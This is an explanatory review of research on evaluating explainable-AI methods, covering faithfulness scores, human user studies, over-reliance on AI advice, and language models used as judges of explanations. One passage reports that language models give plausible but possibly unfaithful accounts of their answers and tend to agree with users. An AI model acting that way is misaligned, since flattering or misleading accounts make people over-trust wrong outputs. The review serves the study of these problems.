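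| Visible parts chosen by | Objects: people | Objects: network | Indoor scenes: people | Indoor scenes: network | Landscapes: people | Landscapes: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 85% | 30% | 94% | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| XRAI | 93% | 50% | 84% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Where people looked | 96% | 35% | 94% | 0% | 87% | 5% |
| What people outlined | 96% | 80% | 91% | 0% | 90% | 15% |

People and the network both did better with XRAI on objects and with GradCAM on landscapes, and Müller and colleagues conclude that the two largely agree about XAI methods. This seems to overstate the agreement. Of the 20 landscapes, the network succeeded on three with GradCAM and none with XRAI. It failed on all 20 indoor scenes, where people had the clearest preference. When Müller and colleagues revealed more of the indoor scenes, the network did best with XRAI, the method with which people had done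 worst. The network also did far better with people's outlines than with the places they had looked at, although people did about equally well with both. The places people had looked at formed scattered blobs, which may have hindered the network but didn't hinder human viewers.

### Bad scores or unhelpful faithfulness

A weak correlation between scores and usefulness may mean that the scores measure faithfulness poorly or that faithfulness doesn't help people much. The lender needs to know which, because a better measure of faithfulness would solve only the first problem.

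*DocXEval* (2026) compared faithfulness measures on models that process documents. Several measures agreed strongly, but two had no correlation with the others. Two uncorrelated measures can't both have a correlation above about 0.71 with usefulness, so at least some popular measures must be mediocre predictors of it.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faithfulness itself helps people by controlling how accurate the explanations were, rather than relying on the scores. The researchers generated wavy lines, each with a peak or a valley added at a random place, and told 200 people that an AI sorted the lines into two classes. A heatmap was supposed to mark the part of the line that decided the class. For some participants it covered exactly that part, and for others it was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the heatmap overlapped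 it. After 20 practice lines with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, still with heatmaps.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Only the position of the heatmap differed between groups, so the drop in accuracy from 69.0% to 54.4% shows that faithfulness can matter a great deal. Reducing faithfulness below 70% made little difference, probably because the heatmaps were already giving almost no benefit. Unfortunately, the comparison between 100% and 85% faithfulness was inconclusive, and Baer and colleagues think real XAI methods may well differ by about that much.

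The experiment used a simulated AI with a very simple rule. Every group had a heatmap, so the results can't show whether the worst heatmaps were useless or actively misleading. They suggest why earlier comparisons found so little. Established methods may differ only slightly in faithfulness, and noisy scores may obscure those differences. The methods also differ in how their heatmaps look. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines.

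### Why an accurate explanation may not help

An explanation, such as a complete list of a classifier's weights, can be too complex to use. Colin and colleagues estimated the complexity of heatmaps by how far a computer could compress them. They found that simpler heatmaps were more useful for the huskies, but the leaf results were inconclusive. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people recognised pictures more accurately from connected regions than from scattered pixels. These results did not match automatic scores either.

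People don't always prefer simple explanations, so researchers can't just add a bonus for simplicity. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested Shapley explanations, the family that includes SHAP, with professional analysts. The analysts were less confident with explanations that used fewer features. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven automatic measures. Only one measure correlated with the overall ratings, and weakly (r = 0.31). Another, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with ratings for explanations about mushrooms and positively for those about obesity. Combining the measures usually predicted ratings worse than guessing the average rating every time. Both studies concern what people thought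 of the explanations, so they are weaker evidence about what the explanations helped people do.

An accurate explanation may also leave out what people need to know. A heatmap shows where a classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If it highlights the ears of both red foxes and kit foxes, the participant still has to work out whether the classifier responds to their size, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues consider this the main reason heatmaps failed on the foxes. They used a program that estimates how similar two pictures look to people, and found that the highlighted parts of the two fox species were more alike (0.38 to 0.41) than those of huskies and wolves (0.24 to 0.31). Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients scored 0.41 on the leaves and still helped people there. Baer and colleagues' heatmaps also marked a place without showing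 whether a peak or a valley mattered.

Finally, the classifier may use a feature people have no concept for. Suppose the pedestrian detector relies on a faint pattern in the camera's pixel noise. An accurate heatmap would highlight a stretch of road, and the engineer would see only asphalt. Real classifiers respond to patterns that people can't see. Researchers can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it almost imperceptibly, and Nguyen and colleagues included such pictures in their study. When the altered pictures showed dogs, people given heatmaps or similar pictures tended to accept the wrong labels more often than people given only confidence scores.

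People can sometimes do well with an explanation even if they can't name the feature it highlights. Of the 23 people who did well with Baer and colleagues' fully correct heatmaps, nine described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, and two described none. They may have learned to recognise the pattern without being able to put it into words. But an automatic faithfulness test can't show whether people could learn a feature from 20 examples or would never learn it, because the test involves only the explanation and the model.

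### Were the tasks too easy or too hard?

A defender of automatic measures could reply that in many of these experiments, even good explanations could not have helped. Müller and colleagues point out that people grasp an ordinary scene almost instantly, so they don't need a heatmap to judge whether a classifier has labelled a lighthouse correctly. Dog breeds present the opposite problem, because someone who can't tell two breeds apart gains little from a heatmap that highlights the dog's chest. If no explanation can help, differences in usefulness are mostly noise, and no measure could predict them.

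This is a good reason to set aside the fox results and much of what Nguyen and colleagues found. It also fits the result of Baer and colleagues, who found that faithfulness mattered in a task designed to be impossible to solve from prior knowledge. But it doesn't explain the husky results. People correctly predicted only about 62% of the classifier's answers without heatmaps and 82% with the best method, yet the removal score still failed to identify the useful methods.

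The reply also weakens the case for dropping user studies, because whether a task is too easy or too hard depends on what people already know, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure. The lender would need to test its officers at least once to find out whether they could benefit from explanations.

### An experiment that would settle it

No study has yet combined explanations of known accuracy, realistic models and enough variety to show whether an automatic score predicts how useful explanations will be in new cases, but such an experiment is feasible. Researchers could train models for ten tasks, such as approving loans or spotting pedestrians, plant a known rule in each model, and check that the model follows it. For each task, they would prepare 20 sets of explanations that vary separately in accuracy, complexity and format. They would then compute the automatic scores and publish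 the predicted ranking of the sets before recruiting participants.

Each set would go to a different group of people, who would predict the model's outputs and try to catch its mistakes. Three more groups would get no explanations, uninformative explanations, or the rule itself in plain words. None of the studies above included the last group, which would show how much an explanation could help on a task. If people who know the rule do no better than people without explanations, the task can't test the scores. Baer and colleagues note that the AI in their experiment was always right, so some of the planted rules should be bad. An accurate explanation of a bad rule should help people reject the model's answers, whereas one that merely matches the task might reassure them.

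Results from user studies are noisy, so researchers could judge automatic scores against how well the results from one half of each group predict those from the other half. A score that predicted nearly as well on tasks it hadn't been tuned for would be good enough to replace user studies when choosing between methods of that kind. If it could only identify the worst explanations, as the threshold in Baer and colleagues' results suggests, the lender could use it to make a shortlist, but its officers would still have to choose from it.

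Cost is a weak reason not to run this study. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, so testing 23 groups on ten tasks would cost about $11,500. Loan officers and doctors charge more than online volunteers, but a score that predicts which explanations help volunteers may not predict which ones help these professionals. At least one of the ten tasks should therefore use the professionals who would receive the explanations.

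## Can people tell a good explanation from a bad one?

A lender that can't spare its loan officers for weeks of testing could show them several kinds of explanation and ask which they find clear, helpful and trustworthy, which might take an afternoon. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using such opinions as evidence that an explanation is accurate, but they might still show which explanations are useful, since people often notice when something helps them.

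Researchers have not tested well whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 user studies in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* and found a lack of validation and standardisation. A high trust score may therefore mean something different in each study, or very little. Researchers could check by comparing what people say about an explanation with what they can do with it, such as predict the model's output, catch its errors or make better decisions.

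### Ratings and predictions

Hase and Bansal made this comparison in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Each student made predictions first without explanations and then with explanations from one of five methods. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output. The models were wrong on half of the test cases, so knowing the true answers did not help the students predict the outputs.

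For the income model, students predicted about 71% of outputs correctly before they saw any explanations.

| Method | Average rating | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| Composite (four methods together) | 5.10 | +0.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that usually guarantees the same output) | 4.99 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary (steps towards a different output) | 4.61 | +5.3 |
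| Prototype (a similar known case) | 4.20 | +1.7 |

Only LIME's improvement was statistically significant. LIME also had the highest rating, so the ratings were partly right, but the composite ranked second in the ratings and last in usefulness. The students may have liked having more information without being able to use it.

An explanation can look reasonable but not help people predict a model's output. One model classified the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was only the word "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for an altered review that began "A teary film". Anchor's rule didn't apply to a review without "bittersweet", so it couldn't help them tell whether the output would change. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct.

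Hase and Bansal also tested whether a student's rating of an explanation predicted whether that student answered the accompanying question correctly, and found no evidence that it did. For the income model, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 was −2.6 to +5.3 percentage points. This range is wide enough that ratings could still be useful to a lender. If the true figure were near the top and held along the whole scale, an explanation rated 6 would go with about 15 points more accuracy than one rated 3. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

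### Preferences that change with the task

People rarely have to predict a model's output in their work, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that testing them on this gives a poor idea of how they use explanations to make decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, they showed people 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four pictures of meals that it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

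In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them received the AI's answers with explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meals |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar meals to ingredients | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI with similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
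| Correct when the AI was wrong: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong: ingredients | 41% | 48% |

When people had to make the decision themselves, most preferred the ingredient lists instead, although they caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals. In one picture, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone who saw the churros next to pictures of fries had a good chance of noticing the error.

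Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists demanding and went along with the AI to avoid the effort. People have to study the AI's explanations to predict its decisions, but they can ignore them when judging a meal. In a small follow-up that fits this account, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight preferred the similar meals.

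People's ratings matched their performance on whether explanations helped at all. With explanations, they rated the AI more helpful (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5) and answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). Their preference for ingredient lists also did little harm overall, because the AI was usually right, and in those cases they did about equally well with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, but all the experiments used one task and an invented AI.

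### When explanations make people agree too much

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and overall accuracy can hide it. Suppose the lender's officers must approve or refuse 100 applications, and an AI gives them advice that is right in 80 cases. An officer who rejects the advice does the opposite of what the AI advised, so rejecting wrong advice produces a correct decision.

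| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 78 |

With explanations, the officers make more correct decisions only because they agree more often with an AI that is usually right. They accept 95% of its right advice, up from 80%, and 90% of its wrong advice, up from 50%, so they have become much worse at telling the two apart. They now catch 2 of its errors instead of 10, and they make fewer correct decisions than the 80 the AI would make alone. A researcher who measured only the officers' accuracy with and without explanations would conclude that the explanations helped.

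This benefit can disappear if the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose a recession changes who can repay and the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, but the officers accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. They would make 68 correct decisions without explanations and 61 with them. At these rates, explanations improve the officers' accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 73% of the time.

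The cost of each kind of mistake matters too. With the explanations, officers reject right advice 4 times instead of 16, but accept wrong advice 18 times instead of 10. Accuracy rises, but the lender loses money if accepting wrong advice costs more than 1.5 times as much as rejecting right advice, because the 8 added mistakes then cost more than the 12 avoided ones.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that much of the evidence in favour of explanations comes from experiments in which explanations improved people's performance but the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, so any explanation that persuaded them to agree with the AI would have looked like a success.

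They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or, for the law questions, a short argument that one of the researchers had written.

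On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI explained its answers with highlighting. Explanations produced no significant improvement in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The people judging reviews were paid by the task, but they had a reason to think hard because they earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

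The book reviews were an exception, because explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to be sceptical. Explanations don't always increase trust either. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment in which heatmaps for a model that estimates age had no effect on people's trust in it.

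Participants' opinions again differed from their results. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations written by a human expert, which included the case for a second answer when the AI was unsure. For beer reviews, 70% of people given these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those shown only the AI's confidence. For law questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. People were not significantly more accurate with the expert's explanations on either task.

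### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

People can also miss errors because they have too much to look at. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model, a linear formula like the lender's. Some people saw a version with two features and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments that both versions priced almost identically, so any differences in people's responses came from how the model was presented.

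People predicted the model's output best when they could see its two-feature formula. But when they estimated the apartments' actual prices, they followed this model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. This was true even in the first experiment, although people there reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model, by 0.25 on a five-point scale.

The last apartment was chosen so that the formula's predicted price would be far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though seeing the $350,000 gave them the best chance of working out what had gone wrong. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

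Two further experiments suggest that the formula distracted people rather than persuading them. People who could see it corrected the model's mistakes better if they had first estimated the prices on their own. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The lender could try both remedies before deciding not to show its officers the formula.

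These results also make it harder to judge explanations by what people can do with them. The visible two-feature model would score higher than a hidden one on a test of simulatability, but lower on a test of catching large errors. The lender therefore has to decide which ability it needs before choosing a test.

### Fraud analysts at work

Online volunteers may be poor substitutes for professionals in tests of explanations. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real card payments to an online shop, where the model being explained was already in use. They were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the payment details. Adding the model's score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter recovered some of the lost accuracy.

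This looked like modest support for explanations until Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as it does in the analysts' actual work, compared with half in the earlier test. The analysts could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they would at work. Each condition, including two controls with random or irrelevant explanations, had 500 payments.

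The researchers also replaced accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally, with the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. Suppose there are nine genuine orders of $100 each and one fraudulent order of $300. One analyst's only mistake is blocking a genuine order, and another's is letting the fraud through, so both are 90% accurate. If half of blocked customers shop elsewhere and a missed fraud costs twice its value, the first analyst loses an expected $50 of the possible $900, or about 6%. The second loses $600, or 67%.

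With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions. Three analysts are too few to represent the profession, and they mainly saw payments the model was unsure about, where explaining its score may have helped little, so the result doesn't prove that explanations are useless for detecting fraud. But the results changed when the researchers changed the conditions and the measure, even though the professionals and methods were the same. A claim that a method "helped experts" is therefore weak support for using it unless the conditions and the measure are also reported.

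Chen and Talwalkar (2023), who worked on the second fraud experiment, describe another in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, which simulated how conference organisers match papers to reviewers. The participants were not organisers. Most of those who saw highlighting from popular XAI methods thought it helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. Participants made better decisions than both groups when a program highlighted similar passages in the two documents, without explaining the model at all. Those who found the XAI highlighting helpful may have been right that highlighting can help with this task but wrong about the highlighting they saw.

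### What expertise and prior belief change

Data scientists should be better at judging explanations, since they build models and often know how XAI methods work. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* by planting faults in a set of income records. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so a model trained on the records predicted a sudden jump in income at that age. They then watched 11 data scientists explore the model with either SHAP or a tool that displays a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can inspect every curve directly.

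Only four of the 11 data scientists questioned the jump at 38. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the 11 noticed 2.5 of the six problems in the exercise but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were popular.

In a survey of another 197 data scientists, no more than 6% could accurately describe what the scores meant on any of the three types of chart. For about half of the participants, Kaur and colleagues had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model highly for readiness.

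Prior beliefs help explain how trained people can accept nonsense. Several participants made up stories to fit the charts. One argued that it was reasonable for the model to predict higher incomes for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit. People can find a story like this for almost any chart, and the chart then seems to confirm what they already thought.

Expertise helped somewhat. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants' confidence in their own understanding also matched their accuracy fairly well (r = 0.49), so people seem to have some idea of whether they can read a chart. But experience did not guarantee that someone would spot a problem. A participant with two months' experience worried about the jump in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience saw no warning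 signs in a chart with swapped names. People also read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

These experiments are several years old, and most used highlighting, charts or examples. Language models can now write fluent accounts of their own answers, which people can understand without knowing how to read a chart. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that these accounts are very plausible but that their faithfulness is questionable. They cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found the accounts persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Over-reliance therefore remains a problem with this newer format. Herrewijnen and colleagues think language models' tendency to agree with users may make it worse, since people readily accept an account that matches what they already believe.

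They also criticise how researchers collect ratings. Technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis may impress a patient even when a doctor would recognise the explanation as bad medicine, so researchers should consider who gave each rating. Raters can also disagree for good reasons. People from different backgrounds may interpret the same post differently when judging whether it is hate speech, and so favour different explanations. Averaging the ratings hides such disagreement. If half of the lender's officers rate an explanation 7 and the other half rate it 1, the average is 4, the same as if they had all rated it 4.

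Asking experts solves only part of the problem. A doctor's low rating of an explanation is a helpful warning about the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful, since the model may really have relied on bad medicine. A patient who can't recognise the mistake can't give that warning. This suggests that expert ratings are most informative where the expert can check an explanation's content independently of the model, as doctors can with medical claims and data scientists often can't with a chart of scores.

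### Studying people without taking their word for it

Someone who thinks explanations need a human reader could reply that researchers found all these failures by studying people. A removal test would not have shown that data scientists can't say what a SHAP score means, or that people prefer different explanations when they have to decide for themselves. If people are so easily misled, testing explanations with them is even more important.

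This reply is a good argument for experiments that measure people's performance, but not for letting their opinions decide which explanations are good. Each experiment on performance used a standard that didn't come from the participants' opinions of the explanations, such as the fat content of a meal, a record of which payments were fraudulent, or a fault the researchers had planted. Without the fraud records, Amarasinghe and colleagues would have had only the analysts' impressions.

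The failures may come from the display or the procedure, which designers can change, so they also don't show that people are hopeless judges in general. People corrected the apartment model better when they made their own estimates first. Buçinca and colleagues cite a similar finding by Green and Chen, in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's.

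People's opinions of an explanation matter for some purposes even if they don't predict performance. A loan applicant who is refused and finds the explanation incomprehensible has a legitimate complaint, and loan officers who dislike a tool may stop using it. Ratings are direct evidence of such reactions, but they shouldn't be treated as evidence that the applicant understands the model or that the officers will catch more errors.

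### When ratings would deserve trust

The lender wants to know whether its officers' average rating identifies the most useful explanation. Hase and Bansal tested the harder question of whether one student's rating of one explanation predicted that student's next answer. Individual habits, such as never giving a 7, tend to cancel out in an average, so average ratings could be informative even if single ratings are not, but five methods are too few to test this.

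The experiment proposed in the previous section, with 20 sets of explanations for each of ten tasks, could answer this question with little extra work if participants also rated the explanations. They should give their ratings before learning how well they performed, since doing well might lead them to rate the explanations more highly. Researchers could then check whether people caught more of the model's errors with the higher-rated sets, and whether this held for tasks that weren't used to choose the rating questions.

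Averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, such as a weakness for confident explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Some of the sets should therefore contain false explanations that are as fluent as the true ones, like the clerk's story about the change of jobs. If people rate the false explanations as highly as the true ones, the lender should not use ratings to detect misleading explanations, however well they predict other results. Comparing professionals with volunteers would show whether expertise reduces the problem.

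Ratings may well be reliable for some choices and not others. In the experiment with meals, people were right that explanations helped them but preferred the kind with which they caught fewer errors. If the same pattern appeared in most of the ten tasks, the lender could decide whether to provide explanations by asking its officers if they want them, but it would have to count the officers' mistakes to choose between two kinds.

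## Can language models replace human judges of explanations?

Testing each new kind of explanation by counting mistakes takes up more of the officers' time. A language model could work through the same applications overnight and do so again whenever the wording changed. Researchers call a model an LLM judge if it rates explanations or tests them in place of a person.

### Simulated users

Programs other than language models can also replace participants. In 2022, Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced SimEvals, which train an ordinary machine learning model, called the agent, to do what people would do in a user study. Suppose participants would see a loan application with its SHAP scores and have to predict the lender's decision. Researchers train one agent on applications with their SHAP scores, another on applications with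 LIME's output, and another on applications with no explanation, using the lender's decisions as the correct answers. They then test each agent on new applications. If one agent is much more accurate than the rest, its explanations probably contain more of the information the task requires.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For predicting a model's output, they used Hase and Bansal's results. For the other two, they recruited 20 online workers per condition, who practised on 15 questions and then answered 15 more. One task was to say whether raising a given feature would raise the model's output. The other was to detect the fault that Kaur and colleagues had planted by changing some high earners' ages to 38.

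| Task | Information given | Agent correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the planted fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
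| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

People's results were far apart where the agents' were. The lender's formula shows why LIME did so well on the second task. A higher income would raise our applicant's score, and more late payments would lower it. LIME's weights have the signs that match these effects, 0.4 for income and −6 for late payments, whereas SHAP's values are both negative, −4 and −12.

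Chen and colleagues also used the agents to help design the study. Using SHAP or GAM, the agents detected the planted fault about 64% of the time with one record and every time with 1,000. The researchers therefore showed people charts of 1,000 records.

Small differences are less reliable. On the second task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, whereas people did slightly worse. An agent's accuracy depends on the information in an explanation, whether or not a person could find it. If an XAI method encoded the answer in the ninth decimal place of every score, an agent might learn to read it, but a loan officer would not. Chen and colleagues recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test with people, not to replace those tests.

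One remedy is to make the simulated user less capable. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, used a decision tree limited to two successive questions, with numbers rounded to one significant figure. One version combines only the two features with the largest scores, as a busy person might. The simulations suggested that faithful explanations would help people predict a model's output or notice that it used a forbidden feature, such as gender. Explanations that change little between similar inputs did better for "what if" questions. The benefit of leaving out minor features depended on how much the user could process. A study with real users confirmed these predictions. However, the simulated users best matched the people who performed best, so they may be a poor guide to the officers who struggle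 most.

### Repeating a user study with language models

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) gave seven language models the questions from an experiment by Celar and Byrne. In the original experiment, people read an app's verdicts on whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit or whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. Each verdict came with a causal or counterfactual explanation. Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, predicted the verdicts in 16 new cases, and stated their confidence in these predictions.

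For each of these three measures, the analysis tested whether familiarity mattered, whether the type of explanation mattered, and whether the two interacted, giving nine results to reproduce. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each matched six. All the models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. They usually came closer to the human results when they had access to their earlier answers. Averaging several runs improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged.

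Six matches out of nine is not much. If each result were a coin toss, at least one of seven independent guessers would match six or more about 87% of the time. The chance of a lucky score is lower here because a match also required the right direction, but the researchers tried each model in several settings, which raises it. They acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the original study. All seven models are now well behind the best available. Newer ones may do better, but their training data is even more likely to include the study.

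### Asking a model for its opinion

A judge that gives ratings doesn't have to perform any task. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, built a system of this kind in six steps:

1. Train a model on a table of data, such as records of telephone customers who may leave.
2. Explain the model or one of its predictions with SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, or one of two methods that summarise the whole model.
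3. Add a description of the task, the data, the type of model and the XAI method. For a single prediction, add the output and some of the customer's details.
4. Put everything into a fixed prompt that assigns the judge a persona.
5. Collect a rating from 1 to 7 and a one-sentence reason for each of eight criteria.
6. Compare the ratings across methods, models and personas.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, took the role of a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager, or an end user with no technical background. It rated explanations on simplicity, clarity, task adequacy (giving enough information to judge the prediction), trust calibration (leading the user to trust the model neither too much nor too little), actionability (helping with the next step), transparency (revealing the model's inner workings), faithfulness, and overall interpretability. The full run produced 138,016 ratings.

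Among the XAI methods, SHAP had the highest ratings for faithfulness and transparency, while counterfactuals had the highest for clarity and actionability. GPT-5.4's ratings for simplicity were 1.84 points lower when it answered as an end user than as a developer. Real end users may well find these explanations harder, but the prompt also told the judge that end users have no technical background and "just want" something simple. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues averaged over the personas when they compared the judge with people, so they haven't shown that any persona resembles the people it represents.

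The ratings for faithfulness are even harder to interpret. The judge can't inspect the model's weights or run it on new inputs, so it has no more access to the model's reasoning than a human rater. It can identify which XAI method produced the explanation, and its training data may include a lot about the reputations of SHAP and LIME. Its faithfulness ratings had almost no relation to the results of a removal test (ρ = −.127), but correlated strongly (up to .749) with stability, or how little explanations changed when the input changed slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this correlation may partly reflect an overall difference between the two methods, since SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated.

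Other models would have given different answers as judges. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed fairly well on faithfulness (.707) but less on task adequacy (.394). Claude and Mistral Small 4 did not agree at all on interpretability (−.015).

### What a correlation of .693 leaves open

To validate the ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recruited 48 people online. Each rated six explanations, all about one customer of a telephone company, on the same eight criteria. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations, which were SHAP scores and counterfactuals for two models. This gave 32 average human ratings, one for each explanation on each criterion, to compare with the judge's 32. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rank orders, was .693.

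A high score seems to show that the judge can tell which explanations people prefer, but the score could be high even if the judge always preferred the explanation that people liked less.

| | People's rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, explanation A | 6 | 5 |
| Clarity, explanation B | 5 | 6 |
| Actionability, explanation A | 3 | 2 |
| Actionability, explanation B | 2 | 3 |

People prefer A on both criteria, and the judge prefers B on both. Their ratings still correlate at .60 across the four rows because both people and the judge rate clarity higher than actionability. A lender choosing between A and B needs a judge that agrees with people within each criterion.

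The results varied widely by criterion. The correlation was 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, .80 for faithfulness, .63 for interpretability, .39 for clarity and .20 for trust calibration. For actionability it was −.89, so the judge ranked the explanations almost in reverse. Each figure rests on only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items agree perfectly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory. They are not good evidence that GPT-5.4 misjudges what helps people act or that it recognises simplicity.

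Even perfect agreement with raters would not establish usefulness, because people often prefer explanations that don't help them most. In the experiment with pictures of meals, a judge that imitated the participants would have recommended the ingredient lists, with which they caught fewer errors. Imperfect agreement adds more uncertainty. Suppose ratings correlate .5 with usefulness and the judge correlates .693 with ratings. The judge's correlation with usefulness must then lie between

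.693 × .5 ± √((1 − .693²)(1 − .5²))

which is anywhere from −.28 to .97. Only a direct comparison with people's performance can narrow this range.

### Scores trained on people's ratings

Researchers can train a model on a large collection of human ratings instead of prompting a general model. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) had 24 annotators rate explanations of image classifiers produced by 20 XAI methods. The annotators answered six questions, such as whether an explanation was easy to understand. The researchers used an existing model that processes pictures and text to turn each explanation into a list of numbers, then trained a small network to predict the ratings from this list. They tested the network on images and XAI methods that were not in its training data.

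The first question was whether the explanation matched how the annotator would explain the label. The best version's predictions had a correlation of about .50 with the annotators' most common answer, compared with .84 for an individual annotator. The .84 is probably inflated, since an annotator's own answer helps determine the most common one. For the question of whether an explanation was easy to understand, the correlations were .25 and .72. This validation is much broader than the one for XAI-Arena, but the first question measures plausibility almost by definition, so better predictions would only make the model better at measuring plausibility.

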